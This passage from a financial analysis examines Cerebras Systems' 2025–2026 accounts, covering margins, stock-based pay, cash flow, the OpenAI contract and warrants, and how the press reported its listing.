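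Sales and marketing expenses more than tripled, which Cerebras attributes to more staff and the cost of launching its cloud inference service. Some of the increase came from giving potential customers free trials of the cloud. Depreciation, the charge that spreads the cost of equipment over its working life, rose from $1.1 million to $7.2 million within sales and marketing alone. Much of this spending was probably aimed at customers who had hardly begun to pay, since the two customers in Abu Dhabi still provided most of the revenue.

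Administrative costs fell by almost a third because Cerebras spent less on lawyers and legal settlements. Higher pay, consulting and professional fees offset part of the saving.

### The case that the business improved

Cerebras's reported operating loss grew in 2025, but its revenue grew faster, so the loss fell by 6.3 percentage points as a share of revenue. A young company can get closer to a profit this way even while losing more dollars each year.

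Administration contributed 9.4 points to that change and research contributed 6.8. Sales and marketing reduced it by 6.6 points, and the lower gross margin reduced it by another 3.3. Lower legal bills are weak evidence that a business works better, but they do not explain the whole improvement. If administration had cost $45.0 million again, the operating loss would have been 31.3% of revenue, still less than in 2024.

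The half-year figures look better for the company. Nearly all of the increase in the operating loss came in the first half of 2025, when the loss doubled from $41.8 million to $85.7 million. In the second half, the loss was $60.2 million, almost unchanged from $59.6 million a year earlier, although revenue had doubled to $307.2 million. The second-half loss fell from 39% of revenue to 20%. The significance of this improvement depends on gross margin, and in particular on an unusually good half-year for hardware.

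### Gross margin on hardware and on the cloud

Gross margin fell from 42.3% to 39.0%, the first annual fall in the four years of figures Cerebras gives. The overall change was small because two large changes partly offset each other.

| | 2025 | 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hardware gross profit, $ millions | 153.7 | 74.7 |
| Hardware gross margin | 42.9% | 35.2% |
| Cloud and other services gross profit, $ millions | 45.4 | 48.1 |
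| Cloud and other services gross margin | 29.9% | 61.4% |

All of the growth in gross profit came from hardware. Revenue from cloud and other services almost doubled, rising by $73.3 million, but their direct costs rose by $76.0 million, so gross profit from those services fell by $2.7 million.

Cloud services also became a slightly larger part of revenue. They had the higher margin in 2024, so that shift alone would have raised the overall margin by 0.7 points. The rise in the hardware margin added 5.4 points and the fall in the cloud margin subtracted 9.4, so the overall margin fell from 42.3% to 39.0%.

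Cerebras attributes the fall mainly to data centre costs for cloud inference. A cloud company has to rent and equip a data centre before it can serve customers, and it pays rent even when the machines are idle. Cerebras's total lease costs rose from $18.9 million to $109.4 million. Leases of less than a year made up $75.3 million of that, up from $8.1 million. These totals cover the whole company, including offices and research, so not all of the increase came from the cloud business.

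The 29.9% margin probably overstates how profitable the new inference service was, because it also includes support for machines that customers own. Cerebras names that support as one of the main reasons this revenue grew. Between the first and fourth quarters of 2025, quarterly revenue from cloud and other services rose by $19.9 million, while costs rose by $30.0 million. Unless the older services became much less profitable during the year, the cloud capacity Cerebras was adding did not yet bring in enough revenue to cover its direct costs.

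The quarterly figures show when this happened. The margins for each line come from the unaudited quarterly revenue and costs in the prospectus. Operating losses are in millions of dollars.

| Quarter | Hardware margin | Cloud and services margin | Overall margin | Operating loss | Loss as share of revenue |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First, 2024 | 32% | 54% | 37.7% | 18.1 | 27% |
| Second, 2024 | 40% | 59% | 44.3% | 23.8 | 34% |
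| Third, 2024 | 32% | 72% | 44.3% | 19.4 | 27% |
| Fourth, 2024 | 36% | 58% | 42.6% | 40.3 | 49% |
| First, 2025 | 31% | 68% | 41.8% | 28.5 | 29% |
| Second, 2025 | 34% | 26% | 31.1% | 57.2 | 55% |
| Third, 2025 | 50% | 16% | 40.6% | 26.5 | 20% |
| Fourth, 2025 | 49% | 21% | 41.0% | 33.7 | 20% |

In the second quarter of 2025, the direct costs of cloud and other services rose from $9.5 million to $24.6 million, while revenue from them grew by only $3.2 million. Hardware hardly changed, but the higher service costs reduced the overall margin to 31.1% and cut gross profit by $9.5 million compared with the first quarter.

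Operating expenses rose at the same time, so the operating loss doubled in three months. Research cost $8.0 million more than in the first quarter, sales and marketing $7.9 million more, and administration $3.3 million more, according to comparative figures in a later results release (Cerebras, 2026).

Hardware lifted the overall margin back to about 41% in the third quarter, even though the cloud margin kept falling. Cerebras sold $26.5 million more hardware than in the second quarter, while the direct cost of that hardware rose by only $1.3 million. If it had delivered more of the same systems at the same price, costs would have risen roughly in line with sales. Higher prices, cheaper production or a different mix of equipment could each explain the gap, but the company doesn't give prices or numbers of systems in its discussion of the quarters.

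The second half's improvement depends on this jump. If hardware had earned the same 32% margin as in the first half, the second-half operating loss would have been about $99 million instead of $60.2 million. Margins have continued to change considerably since then, falling from 45% in the first quarter of 2026, according to GamesBeat's *Cerebras reports revenue up 92% and $14M net loss in first quarter*, to 14% in the second.

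When Cerebras sells a system, it sets money aside for expected repairs and counts this as part of the cost of the sale. According to a note to the accounts, it added $41.2 million to this warranty reserve in 2024 and $21.0 million in 2025, although it sold 69% more hardware. The additions fell from 19% of hardware revenue to 6%, a drop large enough on its own to explain the better annual margin.

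However, the warranty provision in the cash flow statement was only $12.5 million for 2024, and Cerebras lists warranty and rework among the costs that rose in 2025. Warranties also cannot explain the jump between the two halves of 2025, because the provision stayed at around 6% of hardware revenue.

Cerebras used $28.6 million of its repair reserve in 2025, $7.7 million more than it added, so the reserve shrank from $17.0 million to $9.4 million. Newer systems may be more reliable and need a smaller reserve. If not, Cerebras set aside too little. Setting aside as much as it used would have lowered the hardware margin from about 43% to 41%.

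### The loss on Cerebras's own measure

Cerebras's non-GAAP net loss leaves out the G42 share contract and stock-based pay, which is the value of the shares and options employees receive for their work. The figures below are in millions of dollars, and the sum of the 2024 items differs from the total shown by $0.1 million because of rounding.

| | 2025 | 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Net income (loss) | 237.8 | (481.6) |
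| Remove the effect of the share contract | (363.3) | 401.3 |
| Add back stock-based pay | 49.8 | 58.6 |
| Non-GAAP net loss | (75.7) | (21.8) |

Cerebras put these losses in the summary of the April S-1, directly after the reported profit. The company had small adjusted profits of $2.4 million and $4.4 million in the second and third quarters of 2024, then an adjusted loss in every quarter through the end of 2025.

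The adjusted loss more than tripled from 2024 to 2025. Burke (2026), in *Cerebras S-1 Teardown*, an analysis for the research firm Futurum, calls this a 247% deterioration. The percentage is high partly because the 2024 loss was small. In dollars, the adjusted loss grew by $54.0 million, not much more than the $44.4 million increase in the operating loss.

Non-GAAP net loss is also a slightly generous measure of the business, because it includes $26.8 million of interest and dividends in 2025. Cerebras earned this income on money that investors had put in or customers had paid in advance. The company's non-GAAP operating loss excludes it. That measure is the ordinary operating loss with only stock-based pay removed, and it rose from $42.9 million to $96.1 million.

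Cerebras argues that stock-based pay uses no cash and varies for reasons unrelated to its core operations. The 2024 figure supports the second point. That year, $30.7 million of stock-based pay, more than half the total, arose because existing investors bought shares from current and former employees for more than the shares' estimated value. Accounting rules treat the excess as pay, even though the investors provided the money. Such charges fell to $14.1 million in 2025, so excluding them makes the two years easier to compare.

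But removing all stock-based pay goes too far, because a company that stopped offering shares would have to pay more in cash or lose people. One can instead remove only the charges from those private share sales and keep the rest. The choice decides whether the business seems to have improved, as the operating loss shows when expressed as a share of revenue:

| Operating loss as a share of revenue | 2025 | 2024 |
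|---|---:|---:|
| As reported | 28.6% | 34.9% |
| Without the charges from private share sales | 25.8% | 24.4% |
| Without any stock-based pay | 18.8% | 14.8% |

The middle row is probably the fairest comparison, because it includes the regular cost of paying staff in shares but excludes a charge that depended on what investors chose to offer. By that measure, the business was about as far from profit, relative to its size, as a year earlier.

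Stock-based pay can also lead a company to spend cash. Cerebras spent $70.7 million on its late 2025 buyback of staff shares, more than its stock-based pay expense for the whole year. It recorded nearly all of this as a reduction in shareholders' equity rather than as an expense on the income statement, and the cash flow statement lists the payments under financing. Such buybacks are voluntary, but a private company has good reason to offer them because its staff cannot sell their shares on an exchange.

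Even the reported operating loss leaves out much of what employees earned. Instead of options, Cerebras granted staff 11.2 million restricted stock units in 2025, which are promises of shares that vest only after a period of work and a listing or sale of the company. It recorded almost no expense for these units that year because it did not yet consider a listing probable. If it had listed on 31 December, it would have recorded another $150.5 million in expense for work already done, more than doubling the year's operating loss. After the listing, stock-based pay was $155.1 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026).

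### Why cash moved the other way

Cash flow is a useful check on an income statement because it does not depend on the timing rules for revenue and expenses, but Cerebras's cash flow needs as much interpretation as its profit. The table reconciles net income to the cash that operations produced or used, in millions of dollars. The 2024 column has a $0.1 million difference due to rounding.

| | 2025 | 2024 |
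|---|---:|---:|
| Net income (loss) | 237.8 | (481.6) |
| Remove the effect of the share contract | (363.3) | 401.3 |
| Add back other non-cash items | 131.1 | 88.8 |
| Subtotal | 5.6 | 8.5 |
| Customer deposits | (285.9) | 640.3 |
| Bills that customers had yet to pay | 87.0 | (130.7) |
| Inventories | 63.3 | (145.0) |
| Deferred revenue | 109.5 | 38.2 |
| Other changes | 10.4 | 40.6 |
| Cash from (used in) operations | (10.1) | 452.0 |

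Before changes in advance payments, unpaid bills and inventory, operations produced $8.5 million in cash in 2024 and $5.6 million in 2025. These figures are better than the operating losses mainly because they exclude stock-based pay and depreciation. Since they are so close, the $462 million difference in operating cash flow between the two years came almost entirely from when customers paid and when Cerebras bought parts and delivered systems.

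Customer deposits account for the largest part of it. Suppose a customer pays $10 million in November for a system that arrives in March. In November, the company records $10 million in cash and a $10 million liability for the undelivered system, but no revenue. In March, it removes the liability and records $10 million of revenue, but receives no cash. The payment therefore improves one year's cash flow and the next year's income.

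Cerebras held no customer deposits at the start of 2024 and $640.3 million at the end of the year. It used some of this cash to build up parts and finished systems, which is why inventories absorbed $145.0 million that year. In 2025 it delivered products that customers had already paid for, and deposits fell to $354.5 million, a drop equal to 56% of the year's revenue. That percentage roughly indicates the share of 2025 sales that customers had paid for in advance, though some of the drop may relate to services that Cerebras had billed but not yet provided.

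Deposits fell by $320.6 million in the first half of 2025, and operations used $123.8 million in cash. In the second half, deposits rose by $34.7 million and operations brought in $113.8 million.

So the $452.0 million cash inflow in 2024 does not show that the business had become profitable, nor does the small outflow in 2025 show that it was declining. Deposits are also less secure than money from completed sales. A customer that pays a deposit but does not follow it with a purchase order can demand back whatever Cerebras has not already paid to suppliers, and it takes over the rights to the parts Cerebras bought with the rest. Contracts also limit how Cerebras may use some of the cash. At the end of 2024 it classed $361.8 million, or 62% of all its cash, as restricted, and most of that came from customers' advances.

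Combining 2024 and 2025 removes some of the distortion. Operations brought in $441.9 million over the two years. At the end of 2025, Cerebras still held $354.5 million in customer deposits, and its deferred revenue (amounts billed under firm contracts before delivery) had grown by $147.7 million since the start of 2024. Together these exceed the total from operations, so without customers paying ahead, operations would have used about $60 million. Advance payments reduce how much money Cerebras needs from investors, but it still has to deliver what customers paid for.

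### Paying for the cloud

Cerebras's capital spending, which covers long-lasting equipment and property, rose from $23.4 million in 2024 to $382.7 million in 2025. Most of it went toward systems for the company's own cloud. Cerebras also moved $67.3 million of its products from inventory to property and equipment, and moved $26.5 million back.

A hardware customer may pay for a machine before Cerebras has built it. In the cloud business, however, Cerebras generally builds the machine at its own expense, rents space for it and earns the money back over several years. Operations alone used $10.1 million in 2025. With capital spending, which includes the cloud machines, the total used was $392.8 million, whereas in 2024 operations produced $428.5 million more than Cerebras spent on capital.

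Cerebras's 2025 operating loss includes the early rent and staffing costs of its cloud expansion, but only a small part of the cost of the new machines. The company spreads the cost of computer equipment over three to five years, and it recorded only $34.5 million of depreciation in 2025. Of that, $25.1 million fell in the second half, as more machines came into use. Another $163.5 million of property and equipment was still under construction at year-end.

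Investors paid for the expansion. Cerebras's cash, including restricted cash, had fallen from $582.0 million to $376.9 million by the end of June. In the autumn, the company sold $1.1 billion of Series G preferred shares, which brought in $1,083.3 million after costs. By the end of December, its cash had risen to $930.4 million, and it held a further $406.5 million in short-term investments.

The cash flow statement shows $667.6 million used for investing in 2025, which overstates what Cerebras spent because it includes a net $284.8 million moved into short-term investments. The company could turn these investments, mostly US Treasury securities, back into cash within a year.

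If Cerebras had spent the same amounts without selling the Series G shares, it would have ended 2025 with about $254 million in cash and investments. Of that, $229 million was restricted cash, which would have left only about $25 million for general use. The company would surely have spent less, perhaps by building its cloud more slowly or by not buying shares from its staff.

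## Judging whether a profit could last

The gain that made 2025 profitable cannot recur, and Cerebras made a net loss in each of the first three quarters of 2026. A lasting profit would have to come from contracts the company has already signed, above all one with OpenAI. That contract is worth about 40 times Cerebras's 2025 revenue, but the share warrants that came with it and the costly data centres it requires both reduce reported profit.

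### The OpenAI and Amazon agreements

In December 2025 Cerebras agreed to supply OpenAI with 750 megawatts of computing capacity between 2026 and 2028. AI companies measure capacity in units of electrical power because power limits how many machines a data centre can run. Cerebras announced the deal in January 2026 and values it at more than $20 billion, or roughly $27 million a megawatt. OpenAI also has an option to buy another 1,250 megawatts, which would bring in about $33 billion more at the same price. Estimates of future profit should exclude that revenue because OpenAI has not committed to the purchase.

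The OpenAI agreement almost certainly added nothing to 2025 revenue, because Cerebras signed it in December 2025 for capacity it would start delivering in 2026. Any purchases OpenAI made under an earlier arrangement could have added at most about $71 million, the total 2025 revenue from all customers outside Abu Dhabi. Cerebras's 2025 results therefore came mainly from selling hardware to two customers, while its future depends on selling cloud capacity to OpenAI.

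OpenAI also lent Cerebras $1.0 billion at 6% interest. Cerebras received the money in the first quarter of 2026 and is repaying it at least partly in computing. In its report for that quarter, Cerebras lists $21.6 million of bills that it set against the loan instead of collecting in cash. By the end of June the balance had fallen to $918.2 million, although the cash flow statement shows no repayment. Much like the customer deposits of 2024, the loan brings in cash before revenue. Cerebras classed $736.0 million of the loan as due within a year, so a good part of OpenAI's bills during that year may bring in no new cash.

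The third part of the deal is the warrant, which lets OpenAI buy 33.4 million Cerebras shares for almost nothing if it meets certain conditions. Investors in the Series H round paid about $89 a share in early 2026. At that price, the full warrant would be worth about $3.0 billion, equal to a discount of roughly 15% on a $20 billion contract. This is only a rough estimate, because the accountants may have used a different share value.

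The two companies also plan to design future OpenAI models and Cerebras hardware together. That could make OpenAI slower to switch suppliers, but it ties Cerebras's products more closely to one buyer.

The Amazon deal was at an earlier stage when Cerebras went public. In March 2026, Cerebras began a partnership with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, based on a term sheet. A term sheet sets out the main points of a deal and usually leaves the binding details to a later contract. In August, Cerebras said it expected to offer a joint service through Bedrock, AWS's platform for AI models, in the first quarter of 2027.

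### What $24.6 billion of signed contracts means

Remaining performance obligations are revenue that a company has under signed contracts but has not yet recognised. They normally exclude revenue from options and from customers who pay only for what they use. Cerebras reports a total of $24.6 billion in its prospectus and expects to recognise about 15% of it, or about $3.7 billion, over 2026 and 2027. That leaves about $20.9 billion for 2028 and later.

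Most of the revenue comes late because Cerebras records cloud revenue as it provides the service. A data centre that opens in December 2027 adds one month of revenue to that year, however large the contract. Capacity that OpenAI first receives in 2028 will produce revenue for some time after that.

The $3.7 billion due from contracts Cerebras had already signed nearly matches the company's own revenue targets for 2026 and 2027. In November it forecast 2026 revenue of about $950 million on its adjusted measure, and it expects three times as much in 2027, for a total of about $3.8 billion. The comparison is approximate because the adjusted measure differs from GAAP revenue. Still, Cerebras seems to need few new customers to reach its 2027 target, and the main risk is that it can't deliver on time.

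Cerebras reported revenue of $584.3 million for the first nine months of 2026. Even if all of it came from those contracts, the company would still have to recognise $3.1 billion over the next five quarters, or about $620 million a quarter, nearly three times its third-quarter revenue.

Data centre space is probably the tightest limit. 24/7 Wall St. reports that Cerebras has secured 700 megawatts for delivery by the end of 2027, up from the company's August figure of 600. That capacity has to serve every cloud customer, and OpenAI alone is due 750 megawatts by the end of 2028. Cerebras also has to build the machines, and it planned to expand manufacturing capacity more than tenfold in 2026. Its design is an advantage here because it does not need the high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging that are in short supply across the industry.

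A delay in adding capacity would move revenue into a later year, while some costs, such as rent and salaries, would continue. If Cerebras meets its 2027 target, it will average about $710 million of revenue a quarter, so a three-month delay could push several hundred million dollars into 2028.

Cancellation is less likely but would do more damage. OpenAI's $20 billion is more than 80% of the original $24.6 billion, and Cerebras lists its agreement with OpenAI among the risks to its forecasts. The parties can also agree to end a signed commitment, as Cerebras and G42 did with G42's purchase agreement in 2025.

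New contracts have reduced this dependence only slightly. The obligations rose to $25.4 billion at the end of June and $26.1 billion at the end of September. Allowing for the revenue recognised in between, Cerebras added between $1.5 billion and $2.1 billion of commitments in nine months. Wheatley (2026), in *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*, takes the small increase as a sign that recent deals with large cloud companies may be modest. But the same article reports that Cerebras signed its agreement with Microsoft about a month before the results of 12 November, after the quarter had ended, so the $26.1 billion probably excludes it. Cerebras expects the first revenue from Microsoft in early 2027.

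### How a customer's warrant lowers revenue

Suppose Cerebras sells a customer $100 million of computers that cost $60 million to make. To win the order, it also gives the customer a warrant worth $20 million, which is a right to buy shares. The customer still pays $100 million in cash, but accounting rules treat the warrant as a discount, so Cerebras reports revenue of $80 million. Its costs are unchanged, so gross profit falls from $40 million to $20 million, and gross margin falls from 40% to 25%.

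The $20 million is contra-revenue, an amount deducted from revenue. When a customer earns a warrant before receiving most of its order, Cerebras first records the warrant's value as an asset, then amortises it by deducting it from revenue in stages.

In the second quarter of 2026, Cerebras deducted $28.0 million for warrants from its hardware revenue, reducing it from $82.1 million to $54.1 million. The hardware had cost $53.1 million, so the reported gross profit on it was only $1.0 million. A reader who saw only that figure would think Cerebras was selling its computers at cost.

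These deductions will continue for years. The customer warrant asset grew from $152.4 million at the end of 2025 to $1,128.4 million at the end of June 2026. Cerebras will deduct the full amount from future revenue, and the total can rise as customers earn more shares. Cerebras classed $167.8 million of the asset as current, which suggests that it expected to deduct about that much over the following year.

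Cerebras leaves the deductions out of its adjusted results because they use no cash. That is reasonable for judging whether the company can pay its bills, but less so for judging whether its prices cover its costs. A customer that received no shares would presumably have asked for a lower price, and existing shareholders bear the cost when a customer receives shares for almost nothing. In the second quarter the deduction equalled 21% of adjusted revenue, which is too large to treat as a technicality.

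### Other costs in the prospectus

Cerebras warned investors about three other things that could hurt its profitability. The first is pass-through revenue, which it earns when it pays for a data centre on a customer's behalf and bills the customer roughly the same amount. This raises total revenue but adds very little profit. In the second quarter, pass-through revenue was $14.5 million, against costs of $14.1 million.

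Pass-through revenue also lowers Cerebras's gross margin without reducing its gross profit. A company with $100 million of ordinary sales and a 41% margin makes $41 million in gross profit. Adding $50 million of pass-through revenue at a 3% margin raises gross profit to $42.5 million but lowers the overall margin to 28%. As OpenAI's data centres open, the reported margin could fall for this reason alone.

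Start-up costs reduce profit, and they had already lowered the cloud margin in 2025. In the first half of 2026, Cerebras spent $548.9 million on property and equipment, more than in all of 2025. Its lease liabilities more than doubled, from $261.8 million to $568.8 million.

Cerebras was short of its own capacity, so it leased back some systems from customers to serve others. The added cost cut the second-quarter gross margin by about 5 percentage points, according to a summary of the August results call on the brokerage site Webull. The company expected margins to recover from the fourth quarter, when more of its own systems would be running. Its long-term target is a gross margin above 60%.

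The listing triggered the largest charge, a catch-up expense for work staff had already done under share awards that depended on the listing. In the prospectus, Cerebras expected this to add $370.9 million of stock-based pay in the second quarter. Total stock-based pay that quarter was $377.0 million, in line with the estimate. The April S-1 had already indicated the charge by including a blank row for pro forma net loss per share.

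Cerebras's listing led to large cash tax payments on stock-based pay, which companies often describe as a non-cash cost. Cerebras paid $416.0 million in the second quarter for tax withheld on employees' shares. In such arrangements, the company usually keeps some of the shares an employee is due and pays the employee's tax in cash. Cerebras also owed $22.8 million of its own payroll tax. The $416.0 million appears under financing in the cash flow statement, so neither the income statement nor operating cash flow includes it.

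### Three quarters of losses

Cerebras now directs investors to what it calls core results. Core revenue is GAAP revenue with the warrant deductions added back and pass-through revenue taken out. Core operating loss includes the same adjustments and also leaves out stock-based pay and the related payroll tax. The table shows the effect of these adjustments in millions of dollars, with losses and deductions in brackets.

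| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GAAP revenue | 193.4 | 180.1 | 210.8 |
| Add back warrant deductions | 2.1 | 44.3 | 36.4 |
| Remove pass-through revenue | (4.1) | (14.5) | (16.3) |
| Core revenue | 191.3 | 209.9 | 230.9 |
| GAAP operating loss | (15.0) | (477.2) | about (224) |
| Stock-based pay included in that loss | 9.6 | 377.0 | 155.1 |
| Core operating loss | (3.5) | (33.6) | about (32) |
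| Net loss | (14.0) | (450.5) | about (150) |

Some third-quarter figures are estimates. The operating loss is calculated from the 20% gross margin and $266.2 million of operating expenses in a Chinese news brief, 第一财经's *Cerebras Systems第三财季核心营收为2.309亿美元 高于预估* (2026). The core operating loss is based on the adjusted margin of −14% that Wheatley reports. Adding stock-based pay and warrant deductions back to the estimated GAAP loss gives almost the same result, which suggests the estimates are sound. The net loss is the published loss of 67 cents a share multiplied by roughly 227 million shares outstanding in June. Wheatley calls the 67 cents a loss before stock-based pay, but 24/7 Wall St. correctly treats it as the GAAP figure.

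Between the first and second quarters, GAAP revenue fell by 7% while core revenue rose by 10%. Customers bought more, but Cerebras deducted far more from GAAP revenue for warrants.

The second-quarter net loss mostly reflects the listing. Stock-based pay, payroll tax and warrants account for all but about $34 million of the $477.2 million operating loss. That quarter is a poor basis for predicting a normal year, as was the second quarter of 2025, when the G42 gain produced a large profit.

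Stock-based pay, though, is more than a one-time cost of going public. In the third quarter, with the catch-up over, it was still $155.1 million, 16 times the first-quarter amount and 74% of GAAP revenue. The expense may decline, since such awards often cost the most in their early years, but Cerebras will need to grant new shares to keep its staff.

The core figures give a better view of the business, and they have improved since 2025. In the second quarter, core revenue rose 103% from a year earlier, while operating expenses excluding stock-based pay and the related tax rose 56%, to $118.8 million. The core operating loss fell from 42% of core revenue to 16%. One would hope to see this pattern in a company growing towards a profit, but it was missing from the full-year 2025 figures excluding stock-based pay.

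Cerebras came close to breaking even on its core measure in the first quarter of 2026, then lost more than $30 million in each of the next two quarters. Nearly all of the change between the first and second quarters came from core operating expenses, which rose by $26.3 million. Core gross profit fell by $3.8 million even though revenue rose, partly because of the systems that Cerebras leased back.

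Cerebras's cloud business is improving. Its gross margin was 21% at the end of 2025, and its core gross margin was 53% in the first quarter of 2026 and 42% in the second. Cloud and other services provided 67% of GAAP revenue in the third quarter, compared with about 30% in 2025, which should make revenue steadier from quarter to quarter.

According to a Chinese newspaper report, 证券时报's *发布利好，英伟达竞争对手，盘后暴涨超18%* (2026), Cerebras reported core net income of $29.8 million in the third quarter, moving from loss to profit on this measure. But its core operations lost about $32 million that quarter. The difference of about $62 million must have come from outside operations, most likely from interest, because Cerebras held $8.6 billion in cash and investments at the end of June, mostly from the share sale. As in 2025, the profit did not come from selling computers or cloud services, and this interest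 will shrink as Cerebras spends the cash on data centres.

### What a profit in 2027 would take

Cerebras has raised its forecast for 2026 core revenue twice. In its first-quarter results, published in June, Cerebras (2026) expected $855–865 million. It raised the forecast to $880–890 million in August and to $940–960 million in November. The latest forecast includes $310–330 million for the fourth quarter, at least a third more than in the third quarter.

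Cerebras also lowered its forecast for losses. It first expected a core operating loss of 28% to 32% of revenue for the year, then cut that to between 17% and 19% in August. The August figures implied a core operating loss of about $70 million in the fourth quarter, but Securities Times (证券时报) now reports that the core business could come close to breaking even in that quarter. Some of this improvement may reflect cautious early forecasts, since newly listed companies have good reason to set targets they can beat. Even so, third-quarter core revenue was 7% above the top of its forecast range.

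Tripling core revenue in 2027 would bring it to about $2.85 billion. Whether that produces a GAAP profit depends heavily on gross margin. This rough calculation assumes that stock-based pay stays at the third-quarter rate of $620 million a year and that warrants reduce revenue by $168 million. Other operating expenses either stay at the second-quarter rate of $475 million a year or rise by half. Amounts are in millions of dollars, with losses in brackets.

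| GAAP operating result in 2027 | Core gross margin of 42% | Core gross margin of 60% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Other operating expenses unchanged | (70) | 450 |
| Other operating expenses up by half | (300) | 210 |

The midpoint of Cerebras's August forecast for 2026 is a core gross margin of 42%, and its long-term target starts at 60%. At 42%, Cerebras could triple its revenue, freeze its other spending and still lose money on operations, though interest income might give it a small net profit. If that other spending instead rose by half, which is more realistic for a company growing this fast, it would need a core gross margin of about 53% to break even on operations.

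Cerebras is unlikely to run short of money soon, even though its spending will have to rise sharply to deliver what OpenAI has ordered. Operations and capital spending together used about $600 million in the first half of 2026, a small part of the cash it held in June, and it can borrow up to $850 million more. The fourth-quarter gross margin will be the first real evidence of whether a profit is near, because Cerebras expects its own new capacity to replace the expensive leased systems in that quarter.

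## Weighing what reporters and analysts said before the listing

Between the filing on 17 April 2026 and the first trade on 14 May, some reporters wrote that Cerebras had swung to a profit, and critics replied that the profit was an accounting effect. Others barely discussed 2025 earnings because they thought the company's value depended on its growth and its contract with OpenAI. The critics described 2025 most accurately, but the price investors paid makes sense only if they were thinking mainly about the future.

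### Who was writing, and who had a stake

Most of the news reports came out around 17 April, when Cerebras filed, or 4 May, when it set its first price range. The longer analyses are more spread out. Burke published on 22 April. The Tom's Hardware article is undated, but it must predate 4 May because it describes a filing without an official fundraising target. IPO Candy's *Cerebras*, also undated, uses the price range that lasted from 4 to 11 May. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* (2026) appeared on 11 May. Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026) made the fullest case for the company in *Cerebras*, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis on 13 May, the day before trading began.

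Burke's employer, Futurum, discloses that it does or has done research and advisory work for technology companies mentioned in the analysis. Burke owns no shares in them. SemiAnalysis sells research on the chip industry and also buys a lot of fast AI services, which may affect its view of how much others will pay for them.

People closer to the company had much more to gain. Chief executive Andrew Feldman kept 10.3 million shares, worth up to $1.28 billion at the top of the first price range. According to Axios' *Inside Cerebras' IPO filing* (2026), Feldman and the chief technology officer, Sean Lie, will also receive shares if the company's average valuation reaches $75 billion, $150 billion and $250 billion within nine years. OpenAI also stood to gain from a high price, because part of its warrant vests if Cerebras's value averages $40 billion for a month.

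None of these analyses came from the fourteen banks that Cerebras (2026) named when it launched the offering. Keating (2026), in *Cerebras Explodes Into A New Era Of Silicon Exuberance*, puts the proceeds after costs at $5.42 billion, about $130 million less than buyers paid. Most of that difference presumably went to the banks as fees.

### The reports of a swing to profit

On the day of the filing, Bloomberg and SiliconANGLE reported that a large loss had become an $87.9 million profit. In a Reuters article on 4 May, *Cerebras targets $26.6bn valuation in high-stakes AI chip IPO*, Wang, Saini and Biswas (2026) used a different line of the accounts, reporting a profit of $1.38 per share and calling it a turnaround from a loss of $9.90. The Decoder's *Cerebras targets $40 billion valuation in second IPO attempt* said that the company had "turned its first profit".

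These figures match the audited accounts. A reporter could fairly reply to critics that net income is the standard measure of profit and that readers expect to see it. The reports also included revenue growth, which was a real improvement.

But neither SiliconANGLE nor Wang and colleagues mentioned the operating loss or the gain on the G42 share contract. Half a sentence on the gain would have been enough, and SiliconANGLE had space for the number of transistors on the chip and the size of a bank credit line. A tight deadline is only a partial excuse, because the S-1's summary listed the company's adjusted loss next to the profit.

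Readers who combined figures from different reports could also have been confused. Dividing Bloomberg's $87.9 million by Reuters's $1.38 per share gives about 64 million shares, which matches no share count in the accounts, because the $1.38 is based on the whole profit.

Some later reports got basic numbers wrong. On 4 May, SiliconANGLE (2026) wrote that sales had jumped 76% in 2025 to $290.3 million, which was the 2024 figure. With that revenue, a profit of $87.9 million would be a 30% margin instead of 17%. The Next Web's *Cerebras files updated IPO terms* presented the full year's revenue and profit as those of the most recent quarter, a serious mistake for anyone valuing the company. At $510 million a quarter, Cerebras would have had annual revenue of about $2 billion, and a value of $26.6 billion would have been 13 times revenue instead of the actual 52.

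SiliconANGLE also suggested that Cerebras's improving results were probably one reason for its ambitious valuation target. Revenue growth probably contributed, but the profit can't have had much to do with it. At $120, the middle of the first price range, the shares would have cost 87 times earnings, taking the reported $1.38 a share at face value.

### The critics of the profit

Tom's Hardware, Burke and IPO Candy were right on the main point, that the profit came from the G42 gain. Tom's Hardware called the income statement "misleading" and also gave the operating loss, while Burke called the profit "an accounting artifact". IPO Candy wrote in passing that the headlines about a profit came from a non-cash gain and "not real earnings".

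Their explanations of the gain are less reliable. Tom's Hardware attributed it to a fall in the obligation's value, and Burke attributed it to a restructuring, but Cerebras removed the whole obligation after the deadline for the share sale passed.

Tom's Hardware also corrected the 2025 figure but not the contract's effect on 2024, which makes the loss seem to have shrunk. Burke avoided this problem by comparing the company's adjusted losses for both years.

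Parts of the criticism go too far. The income statement follows the accounting rules and shows the operating loss openly, so "misleading" better describes the headlines that reported only the net profit. Tom's Hardware wrote that Cerebras was "bleeding money", but most of the cash the company used in 2025 was invested in its own cloud. On gross margin, Tom's Hardware was too favorable. It correctly reported an improvement from 12% in 2022 to 39% in 2025, but that comparison doesn't show that the margin fell during 2025.

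Analysts who cared mainly about growth had a good argument that if the 2025 profit should be ignored because it reveals little about the future, perhaps the 2025 loss should be ignored too. Burke dismissed the profit but partly agreed with them. In the same analysis, Burke argued that OpenAI's coding tools could use up all 750 megawatts of contracted capacity within 18 to 24 months, and called this the strongest argument for a $23 billion valuation.

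### The case for looking past 2025

Several early readers of the filing focused on the contracts. Axios discussed OpenAI's purchases, loan and warrant on 20 April and did not mention profit. A day later, TechInsights' *Cerebras S-1, Episode Two* (2026) summarised the filing in terms of revenue, partnerships and risks. Axios thought the new contracts appeared to address Cerebras's dependence on Abu Dhabi, while TechInsights considered it unaddressed. Both views are defensible, because the contracts add large new buyers but don't change who paid in 2025. The Next Web's *Cerebras raises $5.55bn in the biggest US tech IPO since Snowflake* (2026) aptly called the OpenAI deal "another concentration of a different kind".

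Xie and colleagues gave the best argument for treating 2025 earnings as secondary, starting from what people pay for speed. Anthropic promised 2.5 times the speed from a fast version of Opus 4.6 and charged six times the normal price for it. SemiAnalysis spent 80% of its AI budget on that version in April, and many of its engineers refused to move to a newer, more capable model because it had no fast mode.

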